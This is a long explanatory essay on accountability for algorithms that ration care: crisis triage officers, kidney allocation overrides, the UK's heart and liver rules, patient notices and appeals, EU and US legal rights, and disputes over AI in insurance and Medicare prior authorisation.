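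1. Activation. An authority outside the ward declares that ordinary care is no longer possible. In San Diego the county's elected leaders and public health officer would do this if the state and federal governments had not, and only after hospitals had run out of ways to add capacity. Hospital leaders also asked to see one another's supplies in real time. Otherwise one hospital might refuse a patient a ventilator while another had one to spare.

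2. Separation. A triage officer who is treating none of the candidates makes the choice. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh recommended this in 2020, partly because a doctor can't easily fight for her own patient and judge everyone's claims at once. San Diego's officers were senior critical care doctors, alone or paired with another experienced doctor or nurse. More than 70 people at a time practised on five invented cases by video. The exercise exposed a problem in the protocol, which the planners then fixed.

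3. Information. The treating clinician sends the facts that the protocol uses. The officer should see the score, the measurements behind it, when staff took them and which are missing. She should not see the patient's name, insurance or occupation unless the published rule counts them.

4. Ties. Scores with few possible values often leave patients level. Only ten of the 29 step-by-step protocols that Fiest and colleagues reviewed had extra criteria for cases they could not otherwise decide. Five of the ten used "fair innings", which favours people who have had less of a normal lifespan, and three used random selection. A few favoured essential workers or whoever came first. Taking the first to arrive rewards people who live near the hospital, and favouring health workers can look self-serving when health workers write the rule. A lottery is quick and treats the tied patients equally, so it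 is probably the best default.

5. Reassessment. Nineteen of the 29 protocols reassess patients, for example at 48 and 120 hours, to see whether they still qualify for intensive care. Without this, a patient with almost no chance could keep a ventilator because she arrived on Monday. But many people with severe COVID-19 needed a ventilator for more than a week, so a committee that expected improvement within two days would have given up on some who were recovering slowly. Families need to hear about reassessment before treatment starts.

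6. Records. The officer logs the beds available, everyone she considered, their scores, the version of the rule, any tie-break or override, and the time. The log has to include patients who went without, because nobody can check whether she followed the order from a list of those who got beds.

The officer also needs to know that the scores can be weak predictors of death. Fiest and colleagues found AUCs from 0.51 to 0.85. In studies that applied Ontario's pandemic plan to real patients, between 27% and 75% of those it would have given only palliative care survived. SOFA, which 18 of the 29 step-by-step protocols used to exclude patients, also overestimates Black patients' risk. These results are reasons not to exclude anyone by score alone while beds remain, and to redraw the cut-off as supply changes.

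San Diego's experience is better evidence about how to prepare a committee than about the quality of its decisions. Devereaux and colleagues report that the network helped hospitals share a scarce drug and supplied protocols to a neighbouring county that evacuated over 500 patients. They don't compare the patients triage officers chose with those clinicians would have chosen using their ordinary judgement.

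### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a large hospital system in California, used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents (doctors in specialist training). Many residents were treating COVID-19 patients, while some senior doctors on the list had been working from home. ProPublica reported the story and the residents protested.

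A manager told the protesters that ethicists and infectious disease experts had spent weeks on the algorithm and that it clearly hadn't worked, which made it sound like a technical failure. MIT Technology Review then published the formula, which involved no machine learning. It added up points for age, for infection rates among staff in the same job and department, and for the exposure risk that state guidance gave to each role. Most residents are fairly young, and because they rotate between departments, they had no fixed location for the formula to use.

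People had chosen all of those rules. The formula probably did what they had written, and the result was absurd because they had not considered staff who move around. Blaming the algorithm drew attention away from who had approved it.

Stanford should have counted the people on the list by job before sending out invitations. The list included only seven of 1,300 residents, about 0.5%, and anyone who worked on the wards would have known this was wrong. The count takes a few minutes and needs no access to the formula. But it helps only if someone has the authority to delay the invitations. Residents' representatives wrote that leaders had learned of the error before announcing the plan. Stanford apologised and promised to revise it.

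### When kidneys leave the queue

Someone at Stanford should have overridden the list. In American kidney allocation, overrides became so common that they threatened the ranking itself.

For each donated kidney, a computer produces a match run, a ranked list of compatible patients. An organ procurement organisation (OPO), which recovers organs from donors and finds recipients, is supposed to offer the kidney in that order. A patient's hospital can refuse, and some hospitals accept more readily than others. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that one large study found a 16-fold variation between hospitals in how quickly patients got a kidney. One reason is that some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys. The kidney deteriorates while the OPO works down the list, so an OPO that expects many refusals may skip ahead to a hospital it thinks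 will accept.

In 2024 surgeons transplanted 4,595 kidneys that had been allocated out of sequence, or 22.6% of all kidneys from deceased donors, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* Out-of-sequence transplants had grown 10- to 17-fold since 2020, depending on the kind. Organ procurement organizations were also departing from the ranked list of candidates much earlier, and the median position at which they did so fell from 393 to 28 (Yu, 2026).

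Supporters of departing from the ranked order of patients argue that it prevents waste. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Following the order strictly doesn't help the patient at the top if her hospital would have refused the kidney anyway, and it harms everyone waiting if the kidney is discarded.

That argument is persuasive after 393 positions and much less so after 28. The chair of the national kidney committee noted in 2025 that OPOs often send out a hundred or more offers in one round. Many kidneys therefore now leave the list before a single round would have finished. People who skip the order may also favour hospitals they know. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* cites a New York Times investigation that attributed part of the growth in out-of-sequence placement to favouritism and convenience. *Out-of-sequence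 placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* examines transplants from 2020 to 2023, and other researchers have found socioeconomic differences among recipients of kidneys placed this way.

It is hard to tell how many kidneys skipping the list has saved. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, acknowledged in April that it had consistently tracked these cases only when the organ was transplanted (OPTN, 2026). If an organ procurement organization skipped the list and still failed to place a kidney, the failure could go uncounted, which would make the practice look more successful than it was.

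There may be ways to place kidneys faster without skipping anyone. The Alliance's *Advancements in Action* describes a revised expedited pathway under which non-use fell by 7% and the median position of acceptance came 290 places sooner, without bypassing the allocation policy. These results are early, and staff were also making more effort to place kidneys at risk of non-use, so the new pathway may not explain all of the improvement.

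### Official action on overrides

The federal government began to act in 2025. In March, in response to a federal directive, the OPTN (2025) produced a plan that began by defining "out of sequence", a sign of how little control there had been. In July the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the OPTN, ordered a working group on the problem. The group's chair wrote in September that patients should be able to believe that departures from the sequence are "rare and justified", according to the OPTN.

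In August 2025 the health department launched a public dashboard. It showed that 15.2% of allocations across six organ types were out of sequence that June, compared with 19% of transplants in 2024. The Alliance, an American organ donation group, published a notice instructing organ procurement organizations to follow the match run and stating that no exceptions for expedited placement were currently approved.

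Writing a good exception has been difficult. One proposal would have let a kidney leave the sequence after a set time in cold storage. Data advisers objected that the computer system could not show how long a kidney had been cold when an OPO made an offer, so nobody could have audited the rule. The OPTN's kidney committee discussed this in August 2025. The objection was a good one, because a condition can't limit overrides if the records don't show whether it was met.

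The OPTN reported that the working group's proposals were still conceptual in January 2026. By April the group had produced a standard definition of an offer that requires electronic documentation, criteria for identifying kidneys that may need faster placement, and a framework for auditing departures. Early data showed fewer departures since 2025. The decline began before most of the new rules existed, so publicity and the threat of enforcement may have caused much of it.

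In July 2026, HRSA (2026) described a proposed regulation that would let the health secretary directly enforce certain critical OPTN policies for the first time. The offer policy went before the OPTN's board on 20 August. A separate arrangement for testing expedited placement may be about to lapse. The OPTN reports that its executive committee recommended in September 2025 extending the arrangement to 31 December 2026. The extension would require the board to approve each protocol, set a time limit for it and post it online, which are sensible terms for any trial of an override rule.

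### Decide, defer or deviate

A model might help identify which kidneys need to leave the queue. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that makes a recommendation when the evidence is clear, defers to a reviewer when it isn't, and flags cases where past practice may have been wrong.

The system estimates p, the probability that some patient's hospital will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping the kidney in sequence risks wasting it, and sending it out of sequence may skip people unnecessarily. If β is the cost of an unnecessary skip compared with the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue, the expected costs are:

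cost of staying in sequence = 1 − p

cost of leaving the sequence = β × p

Keeping a kidney in the queue is the better choice when p, its chance of early acceptance, is at least 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues use β = 0.5, which gives a threshold of two-thirds, so a kidney with a 60% chance would leave the queue. With β = 1, the threshold would be one-half and the same kidney would stay. The value of β can't be estimated from data because it expresses how much unfairness is worth accepting to avoid waste. Choosing it is part of setting the aim, so a public body should set and publish it.

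Two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules drawn from a larger model, are then applied to the donor's details. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the share of similar kidneys that were accepted early, and a model makes a recommendation only if the whole interval lies on one side of the two-thirds threshold. Suppose 75% of similar kidneys were accepted early. If that figure comes from 1,000 kidneys, the interval is about 71% to 78%, and the model recommends staying in sequence. If it comes from 100, the interval is about 62% to 84%, which includes two-thirds, so the model makes no recommendation.

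The system uses a recommendation when both models agree on it or when only one model makes one. It defers when the models conflict or both abstain. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, it resolved 93.5% and deferred 6.5%. The deferred kidneys went to a more complex black-box model instead of a human reviewer, so the test doesn't show how well people would handle them. The decision tree alone was easier to read than the black box and only slightly less accurate. It was correct for 78.8% of kidneys, compared with 81.5% for the black box and 73.9% for a standard kidney quality score.

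The "deviate" part addresses the danger of copying old mistakes. An AI agent based on GPT-6 compared 113 of the learned rules with 18 research papers and two other documents. It could recommend keeping a rule, considering the opposite action or asking for more review. The researchers had told it to look especially at rules that send kidneys out of sequence because of high creatinine, which can reflect a temporary injury in the donor, so it may miss problems elsewhere. The agent is useful for raising questions, but a clinical committee should decide whether to reverse a rule.

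The system flagged 70.1% of the better-quality kidneys that had historically been discarded. Pollack and colleagues project that it could flag up to 43.9% of all discarded kidneys for faster placement. But flagging a kidney doesn't ensure that anyone will accept it, and a kidney that needs more than 100 offers may still be accepted in the normal order. The black-box model flagged 3,300 better-quality kidneys that were hard to place, but also 1,870 that would have been accepted early, so 36% of these flags would have skipped people unnecessarily.

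The training data leave out donors whose kidneys were allocated out of sequence. This keeps the model from learning the practice it is meant to control, but it also removes many of the kidneys that organ procurement organizations (OPOs) thought hardest to place. Before using the system for real offers, the network could run it silently and compare its flags with what OPOs do.

### Correcting the UK heart rule

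The UK's rule for donor hearts was much simpler than any of these models, and critics were able to correct it because they could read it. A heart from a donor aged 16 or over went first to adults in the two most urgent categories, then to children in those categories. NHS Blood and Transplant (2022) had published this order and required all centres to follow it.

Older children can often use an adult's heart. In 2019 NHSBT publicised in *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant* that children waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent transplant, and presented this mainly as a shortage of donors. In December 2023 it removed a height limit that had kept some adult hearts from children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, though urgent adult patients still came first. It reviewed the effect after nine months.

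Doctors at Great Ormond Street then asked for a review of the allocation order itself. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) reports that 19% of children listed as urgent between 2018 and 2023 died within a year, compared with 12% of adults. Rushton (2025), a statistician at NHSBT, found that survival one year after a transplant exceeded 80% in every group she examined, so survival after transplant did not justify ranking children below adults.

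The working group included an adult recipient, a child recipient and the mother of another. Doctors from adult centres supported a change if it would give children fairer access. The group believed the law allows a rule to use age if this is clinically justified. But it warned that a proposal to merge the adult and child lists would make hearts travel further and could lead to more failures in adults. It asked for modelling before any decision.

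By December 2026, urgent children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults for a heart transplant. On 2 December, NHSBT announced that urgent children would get priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the service expects child heart transplants to rise by a third.

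Revision and appeal worked here as Daniels and Sabin intended, but slowly. The revision took about 20 months from the decision to set up the working group, and seven years from the 2019 announcement. Doctors, families and members of parliament had to keep pressing for it. A hospital that adopts a scoring rule should set a deadline for answering serious challenges and allow temporary changes while the modelling continues.

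Some adults will wait longer because the change does not increase the number of donor hearts. NHSBT should publish deaths on both lists on fixed dates. It should also state what priority the most urgent adults have, because the working group thought it unfair to put urgent children ahead of adults in the super-urgent category.

### Who is responsible for what

A hospital could adapt this table for its own score and fill in names.

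| Decision | Who makes it | Who checks it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim | The board or a public authority, with patient members | The public, through consultation | The options, the vote and the reasons |
| The scoring rule | Clinicians and statisticians | An assessor independent of the supplier | Target, inputs, cut-offs, and who would be selected, by group |
| Starting crisis triage | The regional health authority | Hospitals, using shared figures on capacity | The shortage, the start time and the next review |
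| An individual allocation | A triage officer who is treating none of the candidates | A second clinician, on the same day if possible | Everyone considered, their scores, missing data and tie-breaks |
| An override | The triage officer | A monthly review committee | The reason, who was passed over and what happened next |
| A change to the rule | Whoever approved the rule | An analyst who runs both versions on the same patients | Who changes places and when the change starts |
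| An emergency change | The medical director, for 30 days at most | Whoever approved the rule | The reason and the expiry date |
| Suspending the score | The person who answers for the tool | Someone with no stake in it, before it returns | The cause and the patients affected |

In a small hospital, one person may have to fill several of these roles, but should never check their own decision. The supplier can give evidence on any decision in the table except the individual allocation, but should not make any of the decisions.

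## Telling patients and hearing their appeals

The patient has no role in that table, though she is often the first to notice that her record is wrong. If a hospital refuses her a bed or a home visit, she needs five things to challenge the decision:

- Notice that an algorithm took part. Without it she may argue with a nurse who only read out a result.
- The rule for choosing who gets a place.
- Her own data as the algorithm received them, including any blanks.
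- The main reason for the refusal.
- A reviewer who did not make the first decision, can look beyond the score and has the power to change the result.

A hospital can easily supply the first four and leave out the last. Tammy Dobbs knew that a computer had set her hours, and the assessor she complained to could do nothing about it.

### How far patients trust hospitals with AI

Many Americans doubt that their hospitals will use AI well. Nong and Platt analysed a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 adults in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. Knowing more about AI made no clear difference, but people who trusted their health system in general also trusted it more with AI. Hospitals will therefore probably earn more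 trust by consistently treating patients decently than by explaining machine learning to them.

Most people also want to be told when AI is used in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), Platt and colleagues report that about 63% of respondents strongly agreed that this was important to them, and only about 5% disagreed. Respondents didn't have to give anything up in exchange for being told, and the question concerned AI in general, so the result doesn't show that patients want a letter about every tool. It is also consistent with the public's preference for accuracy over interpretability.

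### Notice and consent

The best argument for telling patients is that they can catch mistakes nobody else will look for. Telling them can also affect their decisions about treatment. A woman offered a poor-quality liver has to accept it or wait for a better one, and a sensible choice depends on how soon she is likely to get another offer. If nobody can tell her how her score will change, she consents to the operation without knowing much about the alternative.

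Hospitals object that they use dozens of algorithms, that patients will ignore the notices, and that some will be frightened. They have also never sent patients letters about laboratory formulas. But the old American kidney formula delayed Black patients' transplants, which counts against keeping quiet about such formulas. The worry about too many notices is still reasonable, so a hospital could write to a patient only when an algorithm helped to refuse or delay something she would have wanted, and list its other tools on a public register. In an emergency it can tell her afterwards.

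Telling patients the rule will lead some to exaggerate, especially if the score counts reported pain. But staff can usually check the inputs that matter most, and keeping the rule secret would also stop honest patients from correcting their records.

Requiring consent is harder to justify. If a patient refuses to let an algorithm rank her, the service still has to put her somewhere on the list. Suppose the UK let liver patients choose between the current score and the older severity score. A 65-year-old might do better under the current one and a 30-year-old under the older one, but each one's gain would disadvantage people who had chosen differently or not at all. Patients also can't consent very freely when the alternative is no liver.

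Supporters of consent can reply that a patient should have some say over what an opaque model does with her medical history, and that having to ask would make hospitals more careful. A hospital can partly address this concern by offering a clinician's assessment instead, as long as the clinician applies the same aim and criteria. It should also ask permission before it gives the model information that patients never provided for their care, such as shopping records. For the ranking itself, it seems right for the hospital to tell patients about the model without giving them a veto over its use.

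### When one patient moves up

Suppose a hospital has 30 home visits to give and ranks Mrs Hall 41st. She points out that her record omits a recent admission, and her corrected score moves her up to 12th. Everyone from 12th to 40th drops one place. The patient who was 30th loses his visit, though he took no part in the appeal and may never hear of it.

How much this matters depends on what she complained about. If a fact was wrong, the hospital should correct it, because he was in line for the visit only by mistake. If he has already had the visit, she should get the next one. If she complained that the rule itself is unfair, other patients have the same complaint, so the reviewer should send it to whoever approved the rule, and any change should apply to the whole list.

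Reviewers hear mainly from people with time, confidence and helpful relatives. If a software fault lowers 50 patients' scores and five of them appeal, correcting only those five can push the other 45 further down the ranking. A successful appeal over a fault should therefore prompt a search for everyone else the fault affected. The American transplant network did something like this when it told kidney programmes to recalculate waiting time for all eligible Black candidates, without waiting for them to ask.

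A hospital can hold back two of the 30 home visits for successful appeals. Two people then wait a little longer for a visit, but no one loses a promised place. A transplant service can't keep a spare liver, so it has to settle disputes about scores before an organ arrives.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits when an organisation may use automated processing alone to make decisions that significantly affect a person. If the decision uses health data, the organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also protect the person's rights, normally by letting them reach a human being, give their view and contest the decision.

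Having a nurse approve an algorithm's output might not exempt a hospital from the rule on "solely" automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A triage score that nurses almost always follow could well count as one.

In February 2025, the Court explained in case C-203/22 what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria judged her a poor credit risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy.

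The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company could explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A patient might be told, "With one more admission on your record, you would have had a visit."

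A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. This process resembles the confidential review of a supplier's model, except that the authority or court decides what stays secret.

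The case was about credit, but the right also applies to a hospital that makes automated decisions. The hospital will usually have to answer the patient, even if only the supplier can rerun the model with different data, so its contract should require the supplier to help. The right does not cover decisions in which a doctor weighs a score alongside other considerations, and it doesn't entitle anyone to higher priority. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part an Annex III system played in a decision, but this will probably matter little before December 2027.

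### Home care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

Americans have no general right like this against a private company, but the Constitution forbids a state from taking away a benefit without due process, which includes adequate notice and a fair chance to object.

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities sued in 2012 after the state cut their care budgets. The state at first hid the formula, and people could see only their new total. After a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, the claimants' experts could examine how the state had built it. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the ACLU of Idaho, said the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or plainly wrong and based the formula on the rest.

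In 2016 the federal judge found the budget tool so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. He required the state to fix it and test it regularly, and to give people better notices and proper help with appeals. In a settlement the next year, the state agreed to develop a new method with advice from the people whose budgets it would set, and to protect those budgets from cuts in the meantime.

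The Arkansas courts focused on procedure. People could see their new hours but not which answers had changed them, and the federal court found the state's notices inadequate. In a separate state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, residents argued that officials had introduced the algorithm without properly telling the public that it would replace nurses' judgement. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in 2017. In 2018 a judge barred the state from using it, and Arkansas moved to a different assessment in 2019.

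These rulings protect people in different ways. A state could comply with a ruling about procedure by announcing the same formula properly, but the Idaho judge also objected that the formula didn't work. Neither remedy was quick, and a person who loses four hours of help a day can't wait years for a lawsuit. A service that cuts care should therefore keep paying for the old amount until it has heard the appeal.

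### Human review in the nH Predict case

Insurers commonly defend their algorithms by saying that a human makes the final decision. The litigation over nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, will test that defence. The tool predicts how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

The families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to overrule patients' doctors and stop paying for care too early. According to their complaint, managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is true, the human reviewers had almost no power to disagree with the predictions. The complaint also alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

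The first figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it is not a 90% error rate for all denials, though lawyers and journalists often present it as one. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and nobody would know whether the other 998 were right. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But an insurer can't treat the lack of appeals as evidence that the 998 denials were right, since many of those patients were old, ill and unaware that they could object.

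UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and facilities plan a patient's care. It says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's insurance plan.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. He also excused the families from first completing Medicare's slow appeals process. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (March 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still described the claims against UnitedHealth and other insurers as allegations. Hospitals and regulators should also treat them as allegations.

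### Medicare's AI prior authorisation pilot

The complaint was part of EFF's own lawsuit, which sought records about another use of AI in coverage decisions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run Medicare, started a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Doctors there now need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for any of 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies use AI to help assess the requests. The pilot is meant to reduce wasteful and unsafe care. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an estimate of 207,500 people affected in its first year.

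CMS says technology alone can't refuse a request, and it requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every request a company proposes to refuse. Outsiders can use the records to check parts of that safeguard.

On 27 October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages. They include demands that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes these demands in detail.

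| Company and state | What CMS complained of | The company's reply in the release |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, against a three-day limit | It took full responsibility and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
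| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and a questionable pattern of denials | None included |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension | None included |

CMS did supervise the companies, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But late and blank letters do more harm than they may seem to, because a patient can't appeal a decision she hasn't received, and a clinician's careful review doesn't help her if the letter leaves out the reason.

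EFF had published about 1,000 pages in September. They show that one request went unanswered for 83 days, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix denied more requests than it approved. A high denial rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, particularly for services that CMS chose because it thought doctors overused them.

The figures for Texas come from officials and the press, not from the released records. Human review raised the approval rate from about 62% of requests to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at first, or 58%, so they evidently do not simply confirm the initial decision.

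It is less clear what the reviewers were correcting. EFF attributes the low initial rate to the AI in its complaint. PYMNTS describes the 62% as approvals on first submission, so missing paperwork may explain some of the refusals. The medical director of Cohere Health, the company that reviews Texas requests, expects approvals to rise as doctors learn what to send. Nobody has shown whether the remaining 16 refusals were correct. EFF also compares the 84% with an approval rate above 92% in private Medicare Advantage plans, but the Medicare Advantage figure covers many other services and includes partial approvals.

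A refusal can do harm even if a reviewer later overturns it. Senator Cantwell's office describes a man named Edgerly, whose back pain kept him from leaving the house. His request was denied on 4 March and, after his provider appealed, approved on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection. Hanson points out, however, that the October letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care altogether.

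The way the companies earn money gives another reason for doubt. CMS pays them a percentage of the savings from their reviews, and EFF's complaint puts the maximum at 20%. A company earns nothing from a denial that the patient overturns on appeal. If s is the company's share, c the cost of the treatment, a the proportion of denied patients who appeal and w the proportion of appeals that succeed, its average income from a denial is roughly:

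s × c × (1 − a × w)

A company with a 20% share would earn $200 for denying a $1,000 treatment, but nothing if it approved the treatment or the patient won an appeal. If 10% of patients appealed and 80% of those won, it would earn an average of $184 per denial. If every patient appealed and the same proportion won, it would earn an average of $40. The penalty for losing an appeal therefore restrains a company only if patients appeal, and the nH Predict families allege that hardly any do.

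CMS also adjusts the companies' pay for quality, and says that its payment method discourages improper denials. According to EFF, poor scores reduce pay by only 5% to 10% under the agency's guide. That would cut the $184 by at most about another $18. The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent. CMS would do better to pay a fixed fee for each review, so that a reviewer's employer had no financial stake in her decision.

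The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) sets out the remaining disagreement. EFF asks whether reviewers have enough time and authority to overrule the software. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay, using standard procedures based on evidence, and that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. CMS made this statement before the October release, so it doesn't address that release. CMS could settle the matter by publishing how many minutes clinicians spend on each refusal, how often each clinician disagrees with the software, and what independent doctors conclude from a random sample of refusals.

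The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a proposal to repeal it. The pilot now operates under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and its opponents may try to use the next one to stop it.

### The UK's appeals panel for liver patients

The UK's National Appeals Panel for liver transplants is a better model of review, though it answers a narrower question. Since January 2011 it has considered people who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. It can list a patient whose liver disease carries a risk of death above 9% within a year, if she has a better than 50% chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. It can also accept someone whose quality of life is poor despite the fullest treatment but should improve with a new liver.

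A patient's transplant centre makes the appeal. Each of the seven UK centres has one vote, except the one appealing, and four votes are enough. In ordinary cases the panel gives its decision within five working days, and the chair can decide if there is no consensus after seven days. When a patient may die within days, the centres have 12 hours to respond. A centre can appeal again only if it has new information.

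Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128, or 86%. It approved 93% of the most urgent adult appeals and 80% of the others. Most of the 19 refusals involved cancer. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 98% of those were alive after one year and 90% after five.

These are excellent results, and they suggest that the standard criteria had been excluding people who could do well. But they leave out the 23 approved adults who never got a liver, ten of whom became too ill while they waited. They also can't show whether the panel was right to refuse the other 19. Seven centres made only about two appeals each per year, so many patients may have had a good case that their doctors never sent. Patients can't appeal to the panel themselves, so they depend on a doctor's willingness to argue for them.

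The panel decides whether a patient may join the list but does not set her rank. A patient it approves normally competes under the same rules as everyone else, unless she qualifies for the most urgent category. A listed patient who thinks her Transplant Benefit Score is wrong needs a different kind of appeal, which the committee that reviewed the liver scheme in 2025 recommended creating.

Appeals about listing and appeals about rank need different reviewers and different evidence. In an appeal about listing, doctors can judge whether the patient would do well enough with a transplant without comparing her with another named patient. An appeal about rank requires that comparison. The reviewer would need the score's inputs, a way to recalculate it, and a list of what it leaves out, and would have to make the same allowance for every similar patient. The reviewer would also have to decide before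 the next liver arrives, because surgeons have only hours to use it. Four votes from rival centres are a reasonable safeguard for listing but less suitable for rank, because a centre that votes to move one patient up could push its own patient down.

### A notice in plain words

The letter below is for Mrs Hall, before the hospital has corrected her record. All the details are invented.

> Dear Mrs Hall,
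>
> We are sorry that we can't offer you a nurse visit at home this month. About 200 people are leaving our hospital, and we have enough nurses to visit 30. To help us choose, a computer program estimates how likely each person is to come back to hospital as an emergency in the next 30 days. We offer visits to the people with the highest chance, and a nurse checks the list and can change it. The program put your chance at 14 in 100. The lowest chance among people we offered a visit was 19 in 100. The main reason for your result is that our records show no other hospital stays in the past year. If they had shown one, your chance would have been 24 in 100, and we would have offered you a visit. Please check the information we used about you, which is on the back of this letter, and tell us if anything is wrong or missing. The program has no information on whether you live alone or can manage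 stairs, so please tell us about that too. To ask for another look, call Ruth Mensah on 555 0142 by Friday, or ask someone to call for you. She is a senior nurse who did not make the first decision, and she can give you a visit. She will phone you with an answer and her reasons within two working days. We keep two of the 30 visits for people who ask us to look again, so you will not be taking a visit from someone who has been promised one. Asking will not affect the rest of your care. If you feel worse, call your doctor or the emergency number straight away, without waiting to hear from us.

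The sentence about one more hospital stay is the hardest to write honestly. Staff have to change the number of stays in her record and rerun the actual model, because a post hoc explanation could include a factor that made no difference to the decision. Sometimes no single change would have been enough, and the letter should then give two that together would have changed the decision.

The hospital should test the letter on a few patients before sending it out. It can ask them why Mrs Hall didn't get a visit and what she could do about it, then rewrite any parts they misunderstood. Once the letters go out, it should count how many people call Ruth Mensah. If nobody calls for three months, the letter may be too hard to understand or the patients may be too ill to phone, so Mensah should call some of them herself.
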